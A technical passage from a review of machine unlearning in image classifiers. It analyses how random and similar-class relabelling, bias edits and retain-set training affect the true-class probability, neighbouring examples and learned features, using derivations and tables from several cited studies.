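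Habbati and colleagues credit the method to Golatkar and colleagues, who describe it only as "randomly resampling labels". The results in Golatkar's paper suggest that the draw included the true class. When a whole class was removed, the relabelled model misclassified 90.2% of the forgotten celebrity faces and 88.1% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. If the draw had excluded the true class, the error should have moved toward 100%, the figure for both the retrained model and gradient ascent.

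In the same paper, relabelling only a hundred images had much less effect. Afterwards, the model misclassified 6.0% of the forgotten faces and none of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images. The end points in the table are limits for logits that move freely, and a short run that also trains on all the other data can stop far from them.

Relabelling drives $p_c$ toward zero when the draw excludes the true class, whether or not the program redraws. If the program instead redraws from all classes, as in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark, the push on the true-class logit vanishes when $p_c$ reaches $1/C$. The process then has a natural stopping point above zero, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say of gradient-based methods in general.

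Their underlying objection still holds, however, because $1/C$ depends only on the number of classes. A retrained model would give the cat photograph a true-class probability of 0.70, so stopping at 0.10 is still severe over-forgetting. Under the general rule, a target with $q_c = 0.70$ would fix this by making 0.70 the end point. Methods that take their targets from a teacher model, discussed later, work this way.

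### The noise from redrawing

Resampled labels give the forgotten images a gradient that averages $p - q$ with noise around it, so Golatkar and colleagues are only partly right to call it "a random gradient". The average dominates the motion of the true-class logit far from the end point, but is zero at the end point, where only noise remains.

That noise persists. When ten classes have equal probabilities, a single label draw still produces a logit gradient of length 0.95, about 70% of its length when the model gave the true class a probability of 0.95. With a fixed label, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the model fits that label.

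How far a single draw moves $p_c$ depends on the step size. Starting from $p_c = 0.10$, one draw of the true label raises $p_c$ to 0.23 with a step of size 1, but only to 0.11 with a step of size 0.1. For small steps of size $\eta$, each logit eventually fluctuates randomly around its end point with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\eta/2}$. At $\eta = 0.1$, this keeps $p_c$ mostly between 0.08 and 0.12. Shrinking the steps late in the run reduces the fluctuations, and training on the distribution $q$ itself instead of on draws from it removes them.

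If the random label is never the true class, the gradient on the true-class logit is $p_c$ at every step, whichever label is drawn. The randomness then mainly affects which wrong class gains the probability.

In a short run, many examples never draw their true label, because each example gets only one draw per epoch. Over ten epochs, this happens to about 35% of examples with ten classes and 90% with a hundred. For those examples, drawing from all classes has the same effect as drawing only from wrong classes, and no true-label draws keep $p_c$ from falling below $1/C$. Unless the run is long, whether the draw includes the true class therefore matters less on CIFAR-100 than the end points suggest.

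These labels have weaknesses besides the noise from the draws. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) found that, for removing a class, random labels and uniform targets were worse and less stable than labels from a teacher, even though uniform targets involve no draws.

### Choosing a similar class instead

The substitute label need not be random. In *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the wrong class whose current probability is closest to that of the true class. They work with quantized networks, which store numbers in very few bits to save memory. They argue that labelling a cat "car" contradicts what the model has learned about both classes, and may push the weights in a direction that damages unrelated knowledge. A network with only a few possible values per weight is less able to absorb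 that damage. In their CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between ordinary random labelling and the retrained model was 1.05 points at full precision and 1.92 after quantization.

While the true class ranks first, the class with the closest probability is the runner-up, which often resembles it. But the program chooses again at every epoch, and later choices may not resemble the true class. The earlier photograph has probabilities of 0.84 for "cat", 0.11 for "dog" and 0.04 for "horse", so the first label is "dog". Two steps of size 1 bring "cat" down to 0.28 and "dog" up to 0.67. "Horse", at 0.05, is now closest to "cat" and becomes the next label. Since the rule never picks the true class, $p_c$ still heads for zero if the logits move freely. Once "cat" ranks last, the rule always picks the least probable wrong class, which evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. The end point is then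 the same as for redrawn wrong labels.

Tong and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the gradient for the similar label points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the true label, with a cosine close to 1, because the two classes have similar probabilities. The formula $p - q$ contradicts this. For the cat photograph, the cosine between the logit gradients for "cat" and "dog" is $-0.95$, so the two are almost opposite. For "cat" and "horse" it is $-0.63$. The cosines are the same for the weights of a standard final layer, where each gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the same features. Even equal probabilities would not align the gradients, because training on either label raises that class's logit and lowers the other's.

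A simpler explanation for any benefit is that the runner-up starts with a smaller logit gap. In the example, the gap is 2 for "dog" and 3 for "horse", so a smaller change is enough to raise "dog" above the true class.

Similar labels account for only part of the method's gain. When a random tenth of CIFAR-100 was forgotten, the full method had an average gap of 3.11 points, against 9.89 for random labels and 6.05 for SalUn. It also reweights the loss so that forget-set and retain-set gradients contribute more equally. When Tong and colleagues kept the reweighting but removed the similar labels, the average gap rose only to 4.10.

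| CIFAR-100, a random tenth forgotten | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.76 | 99.98 | 72.43 | 0 |
| Full method | 75.71 | 97.89 | 67.27 | 3.11 |
| Without similar labels | 73.67 | 96.46 | 65.91 | 4.10 |
| Without reweighting | 69.84 | 92.08 | 68.62 | 4.57 |

Forget accuracy was within about a point of the retrained model's with or without similar labels. Similar labels had a clearer benefit on the other data, raising retain and test accuracy by about 1.4 points each. These results fit the stated aim of protecting unrelated knowledge better than they fit a change in where $p_c$ ends, but they come from a single comparison on one dataset.

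## How the push spreads through shared weights

The calculations so far assume that each relabelled example's logits can change independently. But a network uses the same weights for every example, so a step that lowers the true-class probability of one photograph also changes the model's output on others, including photographs the owner wants to keep.

### From logits to weights

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the weights and $J(x)$ the Jacobian of the network at input $x$. The Jacobian is a table with a row for each class and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that class's logit changes as that weight increases. For a relabelled example $x_f$, the chain rule gives the gradient on the weights:

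$$\nabla_\theta L = J(x_f)^\top (p - q)$$

The factor $p - q$ is the logit gradient from the previous section. Changing the label changes only this factor, because the Jacobian depends on the input and the current weights but not on the label.

A step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta J(x_f)^\top (p-q)$. To first order, the logits of any other input $x$ then change by

$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta\, J(x)\, J(x_f)^\top (p - q)$$

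The product $J(x)J(x_f)^\top$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the logits of the two inputs respond to changes in the weights. If it is zero, the step does not change the logits of $x$. The earlier assumption of free logits sets this product to the identity matrix when $x = x_f$ and to zero otherwise.

In a deep network, the product can also mix classes, so a push on the logit for "cat" partly moves the logit for "horse". Small steps still lower the loss on the relabelled example, but the earlier proof that $p_c$ falls throughout no longer applies exactly. It still applies when training changes only the last layer, though the speed changes.

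### The last layer

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and the last layer computes

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

with a weight vector $w_k$ and a single number $b_k$, the bias, for each class. The gradient on $w_k$ is $(p_k - q_k)\,\phi(x_f)$, and the gradient on $b_k$ is $p_k - q_k$. A step on this layer alone changes the logits of another input by exactly

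$$\Delta z_k(x) = -\eta\,(p_k - q_k)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_f) + 1\big)$$

The multiplier is the inner product of the features of $x$ and $x_f$, plus 1. The inner product comes from the weight vectors, and the 1 comes from the biases. The multiplier is the same for every class, so $x$ receives a scaled copy of the push on $x_f$. For the relabelled example $x_f$ itself, the multiplier is the squared length of its features plus 1.

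The cat photograph has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, and its new label is "dog". In this example, feature vectors have a squared length of 10 and the step size is 0.1. The table shows what one step does to the photograph and to two retained cat photographs that start with the same logits.

| Photograph | Inner product with the relabelled one | Multiplier times step size | "Cat" probability before | After |
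|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relabelled cat | 10 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| A very similar cat | 9 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| A cat with mostly different features | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The similar cat loses nearly as much as the relabelled one, although its own label never changed.

In ResNet image networks, the features are averages of non-negative numbers, so the inner product of two images' features is never negative. When the owner relabels a whole class, every forgotten example therefore lowers that class's logit for every image. When the forget set is scattered across classes, each class is the substitute label for about as many examples as it is the true label. The rises and falls in its logit then roughly cancel for images that resemble no forgotten example in particular, but may not cancel for images very similar to one.

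### The bias as a shortcut

When an example is relabelled as another class, the gradient on the true class's bias is $p_c$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers that bias by $\eta p_c$, which lowers the logit of class $c$ by the same amount for every input.

In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted a constant from the bias of one class in a trained ResNet-18 and left every other weight unchanged. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 reduced test accuracy on that class from 93.20% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the model could no longer mistake their images for the removed class. The edit took 0.018 seconds, compared with 1,972 seconds for retraining. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy on the chosen class also fell to zero, with no loss of accuracy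 on the other classes.

This edit removes no knowledge, since adding 15 back restores the original model exactly. Accuracy on the forgotten and retained classes is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has lost a class or just never outputs it. Anyone who can read the last layer can also tell which class the owner removed.

Relabelling makes little use of this shortcut. Zheng and colleagues report a score that can be used to calculate the gap between the forgotten class's bias and the average of the others. After the removal of one CIFAR-10 class, the gap was about 0.05 for random-label unlearning, 0.16 for the retrained model and 15 for the direct edit. A gap of 0.05 hardly affects a logit, yet random-label unlearning also brought accuracy on the class to zero. Relabelling may change the bias so little because, in the formula for the last layer, the bias contributes only 1 to the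 multiplier, while the weight vectors contribute the inner product, which can be much larger.

The retrained model had the larger bias gap in all six settings that Zheng and colleagues tested. During retraining the forgotten class is never the correct label, so the gradient on its bias is always positive and gradient descent keeps lowering the bias. A low bias is therefore normal for a model that never saw the class. Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that keep the biases even, one of which leaves a gap of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the same as in the original model. That hides which class is missing, but it makes the model less like the retrained one on this measure.

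### Optimisers and the size of the step

Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, but many optimisers do not. Zheng and colleagues caution that the choice of optimiser can alter the path of the biases. Adam, for example, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so its first step moves a bias by about the learning rate whether the gradient is 0.95 or 0.05.

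Yu and colleagues' claim that relabelling pushes harder on confident examples is about gradients. Adam rescales each batch's combined gradient, so a forget set of confident examples need not produce larger steps than a forget set of uncertain ones. Confidence still matters within a batch, because confident examples contribute more to the combined gradient. Dolgova and Stich tried AdamW, a variant of Adam, on relabelling and four other methods. It did not improve the results over ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and in most cases it made them worse.

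### Damage to similar examples in theory

Dolgova and Stich work out how much an unlearning method harms performance on the examples it should leave alone, compared with retraining. Their three propositions concern models that are linear in fixed features, like a last layer trained by itself.

Proposition 3.1 deals with gradient ascent in linear regression, where the owner deletes one example $x_f$. Each ascent step multiplies the model's error on $x_f$ by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. It also shifts the error on a retained example $x_q$ in proportion to the inner product $x_q \cdot x_f$. After $T$ steps, the expected squared error on $x_q$ exceeds the retrained model's by

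$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2 \left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2 \sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. Doubling the inner product quadruples the damage, and an example at right angles to the deleted one suffers almost none. The damage also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With features of length 1 and a step size of 0.05, fifty steps multiply the error on the deleted example by 117. This growth comes from the squared loss, whose gradient has no upper limit, unlike the logit gradient of cross-entropy.

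Proposition 3.2 covers random labels in two-class logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. A two-class model needs only one logit, the log-odds of the first class, which is zero at even odds. The program labels each forgotten example by a fresh coin flip at every step, so the label is sometimes correct. The proposition also assumes that the original and retrained models agree on every retained example. With one forgotten example and no weight decay (a small pull on all weights toward zero), it reduces to

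$$z_T(x_q) - z_{\text{retrain}}(x_q) = \frac{x_q \cdot x_f}{x_f \cdot x_f}\,\big(z_T(x_f) - z_0(x_f)\big)$$

The retained example's logit moves by a fixed fraction of the change in the forgotten example's logit. Suppose both start at a probability of 0.99 for the same class, and the coin flips bring the forgotten one to 0.50. The retained example drops to 0.91 if the fraction is 0.5, and to 0.61 if it is 0.9. With several forgotten examples, a set of coefficients replaces the fraction and describes how much of $x_q$ lies in the directions that the forgotten examples' features span. The noise from the coin flips reaches retained examples through the same coefficients.

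The proof requires only that every update be a combination of the forgotten examples' features, so the equation holds for any choice of labels, including a fixed wrong label. With a fixed wrong label, the forgotten example's logit falls without limit and lowers the logits of similar examples too. With a fraction of 0.5, the retained example's true-class probability falls to 0.5 when the forgotten example's reaches 0.01. So in this linear setting, continuing to lower a probability that is already near zero further harms similar examples.

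Under coin-flip labels, the drift to even odds eventually reaches every input. Dolgova and Stich prove this for the expected logits, given some weight decay and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. A retrained model would not end at even odds on everything. The coin flips cause the drift only in the directions of the forgotten examples, and weight decay removes the part of each logit that comes from other directions. Without weight decay, a retained example would keep that part. Their CIFAR-100 experiments used a weight decay of one millionth, which has almost no effect over 20 epochs, so the limit applies to a much longer run than anyone would choose.

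Proposition 3.3 adds training on the whole retain set with correct labels. As the weight decay goes to zero, the expected logits of the retained training examples return to their retrained values. The repair does not extend to new inputs. If the features of a new photograph are a weighted sum of the training examples' features, with weight $v$ on the forgotten example, then

$$z(x_q) = z_{\text{retrain}}(x_q) - v\, z_{\text{retrain}}(x_f)$$

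A model retrained without the forgotten example would still assign some probability to its true class, based on what it learned from the retained examples. Training on random labels pushes that probability toward zero. Because the same weights also process new photographs, a similar photograph loses some of its true-class probability too.

For example, suppose that the retrained model gives the forgotten photograph a true-class probability of 0.70 and a new, similar photograph 0.80, and that $v$ is 0.5. After coin-flip unlearning with full retain-set training, the new photograph gets 0.72. If a fixed wrong label pushed the forgotten photograph down to 0.01 instead, the same algebra would give the new one 0.21. Retain-set training can preserve the predictions on retained examples in both cases, but how much the predictions on similar unseen examples suffer depends on how far the forgotten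 example's probability has fallen below the retrained level.

### Measurements on neighbours

Dolgova and Stich first looked for this pattern on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed the digit 9 with gradient ascent and with random labels on the forget set alone, and repeated each experiment ten times. Under both methods, digits with features closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining.

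They then deleted a random half of the "couch" images in CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-56. The other half stayed in the retain set, so a good method should leave the model able to classify those images. Accuracy on the retained couches was 99.7% after retraining and 88.2% after random-label unlearning. The relabelling runs took about as long as fine-tuning on the retain set, which suggests that those runs also trained on it. If so, the repair guaranteed in the limit by Proposition 3.3 was far from complete after 20 epochs.

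The wrong labels cause only part of this loss. Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set without relabelling, also lowered accuracy on the retained couches, to 95.2%. The table shows the same comparison for five more classes with half their examples deleted, and for couches with 90% deleted. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

| Class partly deleted | Retrained (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Random-label (%) | Gradient ascent (%) |
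|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 99.7 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 66.6 |
| Oak tree | 98.9 | 90.0 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| Shark | 99.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 56.6 |
| Hamster | 100.0 | 91.9 | 89.0 | 69.3 |
| Road | 100.0 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 72.2 |
| Apple | 99.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 71.0 |
| Couch, 90% deleted | 98.8 | 92.0 | 68.0 | 32.4 |

Random labels did worse than fine-tuning in every row. The extra loss ranged from one point for apples to 24 points when only a tenth of the couches remained. The runs also varied a good deal. The standard deviation for oak trees was 27 points, so that row means little by itself.

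The half-deletion figures in the gradient ascent column should be read with some care because they depend partly on how Dolgova and Stich chose the settings. They picked the setting with the lowest forget accuracy among those that kept at least 70% accuracy on the class's retained images, without looking at the retrained model. Several of the figures are close to that threshold. A more cautious rule would have produced less damage and less forgetting.

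Averages over the whole retain set hide most of this damage. In the first couch experiment, gradient ascent scored 98.6% on all retained images, only 1.3 points below retraining, but it lost 33 points on the retained couches.

The evidence for unseen images is mixed. Test accuracy on couches was 50.2% after relabelling and 49.6% after retraining, so relabelling did not make new couches harder to recognise. However, it also left the deleted couches easier to recognise than retraining does. For the other five classes, test accuracy was 3.6 to 9.5 points below the retrained model's. As a remedy, Dolgova and Stich propose Local Teacher Distillation, which replaces the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on retained neighbours.

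### Whether it matters which weights change

Habbati and colleagues found that updating the half of the weights selected by SalUn left about as much class information in the network as updating a random half or all of them. They removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18, using three random seeds per class.

Accuracy on the removed class fell to zero in every version. Another test examined what remained inside the network by averaging the features of five images from the removed class and measuring how often other images of that class lay closer to this average than to the average of any other class.

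| Weights open to training | Images of the removed class recovered from features (%) |
|---|---|
| SalUn's half | 93.2 |
| A random half | 93.9 |
| All | 93.6 |
| Retrained model | 41.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 |

The three unlearned versions were equivalent to each other within a margin of five points, and all were far from the retrained model. On CIFAR-100 this measure was too noisy to show whether they were equivalent, but a linear classifier trained on the features gave equivalent results for all three.

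The result for the random half is unsurprising given the Jacobian formula. Updating only some of the weights inserts a mask $M$, a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, so the change in another input's logits becomes $-\eta\,J(x)\,M\,J(x_f)^\top(p-q)$. Averaged over random halves, $M$ is half the identity matrix. To first order, updating a random half therefore has the same effect on average as updating all the weights with half the step size, and the push spreads over other inputs in the same pattern.

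Habbati and colleagues attribute the result for SalUn's half of the weights to where the gradient is large. The last two of the network's four main blocks, together with the final layer, carried about 99% of the squared length of the random-label gradient on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. The gradient on the retain set was concentrated in much the same way, so the concentration is a property of the trained network, not of the class to be forgotten. SalUn picks weights that matter for training in general, since its selections overlapped about as much with selections for other classes as with selections made from the retain set, and only slightly more than chance.

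They then froze the last block and the final layer and trained only the earlier weights, about a quarter of the total. Accuracy on the removed class still fell to between 0 and 4% in all 60 runs. The earlier layers can lower $p_c$ by changing the features that reach the last layer, so relabelling can suppress a class without updating the late layers, where the gradient is concentrated.

After this early-layer update, a linear classifier could still identify the removed class from the model's features 96.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% after SalUn. The score was 91.8% for the retrained model, which was never trained on that class. Features learned from other classes evidently help identify the removed one too, so a high score is weak evidence that a model retains information about the class. The recovery figures in the table distinguish the models much better.

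On CIFAR-10, the model classified new images of a removed class mainly as the same wrong class, whether unlearning updated SalUn's half of the weights, a random half or all of them. Random labels favour no wrong class, so when unlearning lowers the true class's logit, the class that was already second probably becomes the top prediction.

### Features that relabelling does not recover

Two models can give the same outputs while representing the inputs differently. A training step on one example that updates the last layer's weight vectors changes the outputs on other examples in proportion to the inner products between their features and that example's, so models with different inner products can disagree after a single step. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that the disagreement between two such models, summed over one separate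 step on each example and scaled for the size of each step, equals the squared difference between their tables of inner products. Matching outputs are therefore not enough for an owner who plans to keep training the model or to unlearn again.

They also show that unlearning may require features the original model never had. In their example, each input contains two signals that are either positive or negative, plus a shortcut that always matches the label. The label equals the product of the two signals in the retain set and the opposite of that product in the forget set. The forget set may be an arbitrarily small share $\varepsilon$ of the data, but its signals are strong enough to cancel the product rule over the full data.

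Theorem 4.1 states that training on all the data produces a model that relies on the shortcut and never learns the product. Retraining without the forget set removes the cancellation, so the model learns the product and the shortcut's share of the variation in its features tends to zero.

Theorem 4.2 states that random labels do not cause this change, with or without retain-set training. The shortcut's strength relative to the product tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 49.5 when the forget set is 1% of the data, whereas under retraining it tends to zero. When the owner trains on the forget set alone, this happens because coin-flip labels drive the logits of the forgotten examples to zero. The shortcut and the product rule push those logits in opposite directions, so the model learns just enough of the product to cancel the shortcut.

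This result depends on the coin flips. If each forgotten example instead always gets its one wrong label, that label equals the product of the two signals, which is also the rule in the retain set. Under the same equations, the shortcut's relative strength then goes to zero, as it does in retraining. The retrained model applies the product rule to the forgotten examples and gives their original labels a probability near zero, so driving $p_c$ toward zero is correct in this example, which resembles removing mislabelled data.

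By Theorem 4.3, gradient ascent reaches the retrained balance of features, but its training time approaches that of retraining from scratch when the initial weights are very small or the shortcut is very strong. Gradient ascent starts slowly because it barely changes the model's predictions on examples it is already confident about, and longer original training makes the model more confident.

Dolgova and colleagues tested whether real networks show a similar mismatch. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-100 and removed 20 of the 100 classes with eight unlearning methods. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model reached 90.29% accuracy on the flowers and the original model 89.71%. Random-label unlearning gave 75.46%, the lowest of the eight methods, and the highest score on a measure of how many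 of the retrained model's features were missing.

Fine-tuning on the retain set alone gave 79.62%, so continued training lowered the score by more than ten points even without any wrong labels. The relabelling may account for only about four of the fifteen points lost. A high score on the flowers also doesn't show that a method has unlearned anything. A method based on influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change without the deleted data, scored 89.69% but left the features almost the same as the original model's.

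Dolgova and colleagues also tested whether the missing features caused the drop in accuracy. SalUn, which uses the random-label loss, had scored 80.40% on the flowers. They took the missing features from the retrained model and added them to the representations of networks unlearned with SalUn. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not.

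## Whether the true-class probability ends below that of a retrained model

Relabelling lowers the true-class probability $p_c$, which the owner wants at first. Over-forgetting begins only when $p_c$ drops more than the tolerance $\tau$ below $p_c^*$, the value that a retrained model would give the same example. Yu and colleagues state that the original model gives an example at least as high a true-class probability as the retrained model does (Proposition 2), and that an unlearning method that can use only the forget set is prone to severe over-forgetting (Proposition 1). Proposition 2 has a short proof, but whether Proposition 1 is true depends on when training stops.

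### Where the fall starts

Proposition 2 concerns the removal of a single example. Let $\ell(\theta) = -\log p_c$ be the loss on that example and $L_*(\theta)$ the total loss on all the others. The original weights $\theta_o$ minimise $L_* + \ell$, while the retrained weights $\theta_*$ minimise $L_*$ alone. Therefore

$$L_*(\theta_o) + \ell(\theta_o) \le L_*(\theta_*) + \ell(\theta_*) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_*(\theta_*) \le L_*(\theta_o)$$

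Adding the two inequalities cancels every $L_*$ term and leaves $\ell(\theta_o) \le \ell(\theta_*)$. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the original model's $p_c$ is at least $p_c^*$.

The proof applies to any model, but it assumes that both training runs reach an exact minimum. Real networks start from random weights and stop early, so chance can reverse the order on a particular example. Yu and colleagues therefore write that the inequality "generally holds".

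For a forget set of many examples, the same algebra applies only to the total loss, and the loss on a single example can fall after retraining. Suppose the forget set contains two nearly identical photographs of a cat, one labelled "cat" and the other mislabelled "dog". The original model cannot distinguish them and gives each label 0.50. A model retrained without them might give "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.20 on both. The probability of the assigned label then rises from 0.50 to 0.80 on the first photograph and drops to 0.20 on the second. The total loss still rises, from 1.39 to 1.83, as the algebra requires.

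In practice, the original model nearly always gives the true class a higher probability than the retrained model does. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026), the original ResNet-18 correctly classified all of a randomly chosen tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, while a model retrained without that tenth classified 94.28% of it correctly. The gap in probability varies widely between examples. Yoo and colleagues compared the two models' confidence on each forgotten example and found that retraining hardly changed it where the original model was most confident. Confidence dropped more on the examples where it was lower to begin with, which lie farther from the centre of their class in the model's features, and these examples accounted for most of the retrained model's mistakes.

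### When the fall goes too far

The argument for Proposition 1 has two parts. The gradient on a relabelled example keeps pushing $p_c$ down, and a retrained model usually still gives the true class some probability on the forgotten example, because it has learned the class from the retain set. Together these establish that the method pushes $p_c$ down and has no target for it, since $p_c^*$ does not appear in the loss. They do not establish the words "prone to" and "frequently", which are a prediction about how people run the method, because the proof does not specify the number or size of the steps.

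A weaker claim does follow mathematically for examples that the original model classifies correctly, provided the wrong label stays fixed and the logits move freely. For such an example, $p_c$ falls steadily toward zero. If it starts above $p_c^* - \tau$ and that level is positive, it crosses the level exactly once, and the example is over-forgotten from then on but not before. If $p_c^*$ is smaller than $\tau$, over-forgetting is impossible, because a probability cannot be negative.

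The crossing time differs between examples, so no single stopping time suits the whole forget set. The table applies the exact two-class solution to two invented examples that follow the pattern Yoo and colleagues found. Here $t$ is the sum of the step sizes.

| | Well-learned example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|
| $p_c$ under the original model | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| $p_c^*$ under the retrained model | 0.99 | 0.20 |
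| $p_c$ after relabelling to $t = 1$ | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| $p_c$ after relabelling to $t = 3$ | 0.77 | 0.22 |

If the owner stops at $t = 1$, the true-class probability matches the retrained model's for the well-learned example but is 0.32 too high for the borderline one. By $t = 3$, it matches for the borderline example but is 0.22 too low for the well-learned one. Relabelling does the most unnecessary harm to examples that a retrained model would have classified correctly anyway.

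### What training on the retain set changes

Most methods also train on the retain set, which Yu and colleagues describe as a way to counteract the push. A simplified case illustrates how far this can help. Suppose a forgotten photograph and a retained photograph of the same class look identical to a two-class model, so that both get the same true-class probability $p$. Relabelling the forgotten one contributes $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss. The retained one keeps its correct label and contributes $-\kappa \log p$, where $\kappa$ is its weight relative to the forgotten one. The total is smallest where the two slopes cancel:

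$$\frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{\kappa}{p} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

The loss weights and the number of lookalikes determine where $p$ settles. With no retain data, $\kappa$ is 0 and $p$ goes to 0. Equal weights give 0.5, and nine identical retained photographs for each forgotten one give 0.9. A retrained model would see only the correctly labelled photographs, so it would put $p$ close to 1 in all of these cases except the first. The retain data therefore keep $p$ above zero but below the retrained value, and the retained photograph's probability falls too.

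This is only an illustration, because a real network can usually tell two photographs apart. It can then fit both labels, and the forgotten photograph's probability can still approach zero while the retained one's approaches 1. Similarity affects how long that takes. In a linear last layer without biases, let both feature vectors have length 1 and inner product $\rho$, and let $\kappa$ be 1. The difference between the two photographs' logit gaps grows at the rate

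$$2(1-\rho)\,(p_f + 1 - p_r)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the true-class probabilities of the forgotten and the retained photograph. If both start at 0.50, the forgotten one reaches 0.10 after $5.1/(1-\rho)$ units of $t$. That is 5.1 units when the features have nothing in common and 51 when $\rho$ is 0.9. A run of ordinary length may therefore end near the balance point for very similar images and near zero for distinctive ones.

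With more than two classes, the balance point also affects whether the model still classifies the photograph correctly. Random wrong labels divide the remaining $1/(1+\kappa)$ among $C-1$ classes, so the true class ranks first as long as $\kappa$ exceeds $1/(C-1)$. If all the images of a class looked identical and counted equally, this would hold whenever the owner had kept more than $1/C$ of the class. Forgetting 90% of a class in a hundred-class model would then leave the true class with a probability of 0.10 and each wrong class with only about 0.009, so the model would still classify every forgotten image correctly.

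### Forget accuracy after removing scattered examples

Yu and colleagues made the widest set of comparisons. They tuned each unlearning method's learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.02 and trained the retrained models for 150 epochs. Random-label unlearning kept retain accuracy above 95% in all the runs below, so it almost certainly used the retain set. These runs do not directly test Proposition 1, which concerns training on the forget set alone. VGG-16 is an older image network than ResNet-18.

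| Dataset and network | Share forgotten | Retrained forget accuracy (%) | Random-label forget accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10% | 64.82 | 31.07 | −33.75 |
| | 20% | 62.09 | 47.49 | −14.60 |
| | 30% | 57.13 | 44.24 | −12.89 |
| | 40% | 53.01 | 33.86 | −19.15 |
| | 50% | 48.44 | 67.78 | +19.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 20% | 48.87 | 32.47 | −16.40 |
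| | 30% | 44.57 | 31.76 | −12.81 |
| | 50% | 40.60 | 32.16 | −8.44 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40% | 65.94 | 72.37 | +6.43 |

Random-label unlearning left the true-class probability below the retrained model's in seven of the nine settings, often by a wide margin, and above it in two. Over-forgetting is therefore common when the forget set is scattered across classes, but it doesn't always happen.

The first three CIFAR-100 rows appear to contain typing errors. For the retrained model and most methods in that experiment, forget accuracy and the membership inference score add up to 100. For random-label unlearning, they add up to exactly 80, 90 and 110 when 10%, 20% and 30% of the data are forgotten. If the errors are in the forget accuracies, the correct values would be 51.07, 57.49 and 34.24, all still below the retrained model's.

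The reversal at 50% is hard to explain by the size of the forget set. The retrained model's accuracy drops as more data are removed, which makes a reversal more likely, but it drops by less than five points between 40% and 50%, while the accuracy after random-label unlearning doubles. The learning rate and number of epochs chosen for each setting may matter more.

A model owner without a retrained model can still detect large errors of this kind by comparing accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on the test set. A retrained model should do about equally well on both if the classes are mixed in similar proportions. In the 10% setting, the retrained model scored 64.82% on the forget set and 64.24% on the test set. After random-label unlearning, the model scored 31.07% and 62.22%, so it did far worse on the forgotten images than on test images it had never seen.

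SalUn, which applies the random-label loss to half of the weights, came much closer in the same experiments. On CIFAR-100 it was about two points below retraining when 20%, 30% or 40% of the data were forgotten, and one point above at 10%. On Tiny-ImageNet it was between two and six points below. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, however, Mirlach and colleagues found it above retraining at every size they tried, averaged over three runs:

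| Share of CIFAR-10 forgotten | Retrained forget accuracy (%) | SalUn forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.22 | 96.59 |
| 10% | 94.28 | 97.87 |
| 50% | 90.89 | 93.11 |

Fan and colleagues' own figures for SalUn on CIFAR-10 were also above retraining, by about two points.

### When accuracy and probability disagree

Over-forgetting is defined by $p_c$, and forget accuracy is an unreliable substitute for it. Suppose a retrained model gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on three quarters of the forget set and 0.10 on the rest. Its forget accuracy is 75% and its mean $p_c$ is 0.74. An unlearned model that gives the true class 0.55 on every example has a forget accuracy of 100%. By accuracy, it has forgotten too little, but it has over-forgotten the three quarters of examples where the retrained model's $p_c$ is 0.95.

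Yu and colleagues plotted the distribution of $p_c$ over a randomly chosen 20% of CIFAR-100 after unlearning with SalUn and after retraining, and repeated this in several other settings. The distribution after SalUn was consistently lower. In a nearly identical setting, SalUn's forget accuracy was only 2.4 points below the retrained model's, so accuracy alone may understate how far the probabilities fell. The plots don't pair each example's two probabilities, so they don't show how many examples fell below their own retrained values.

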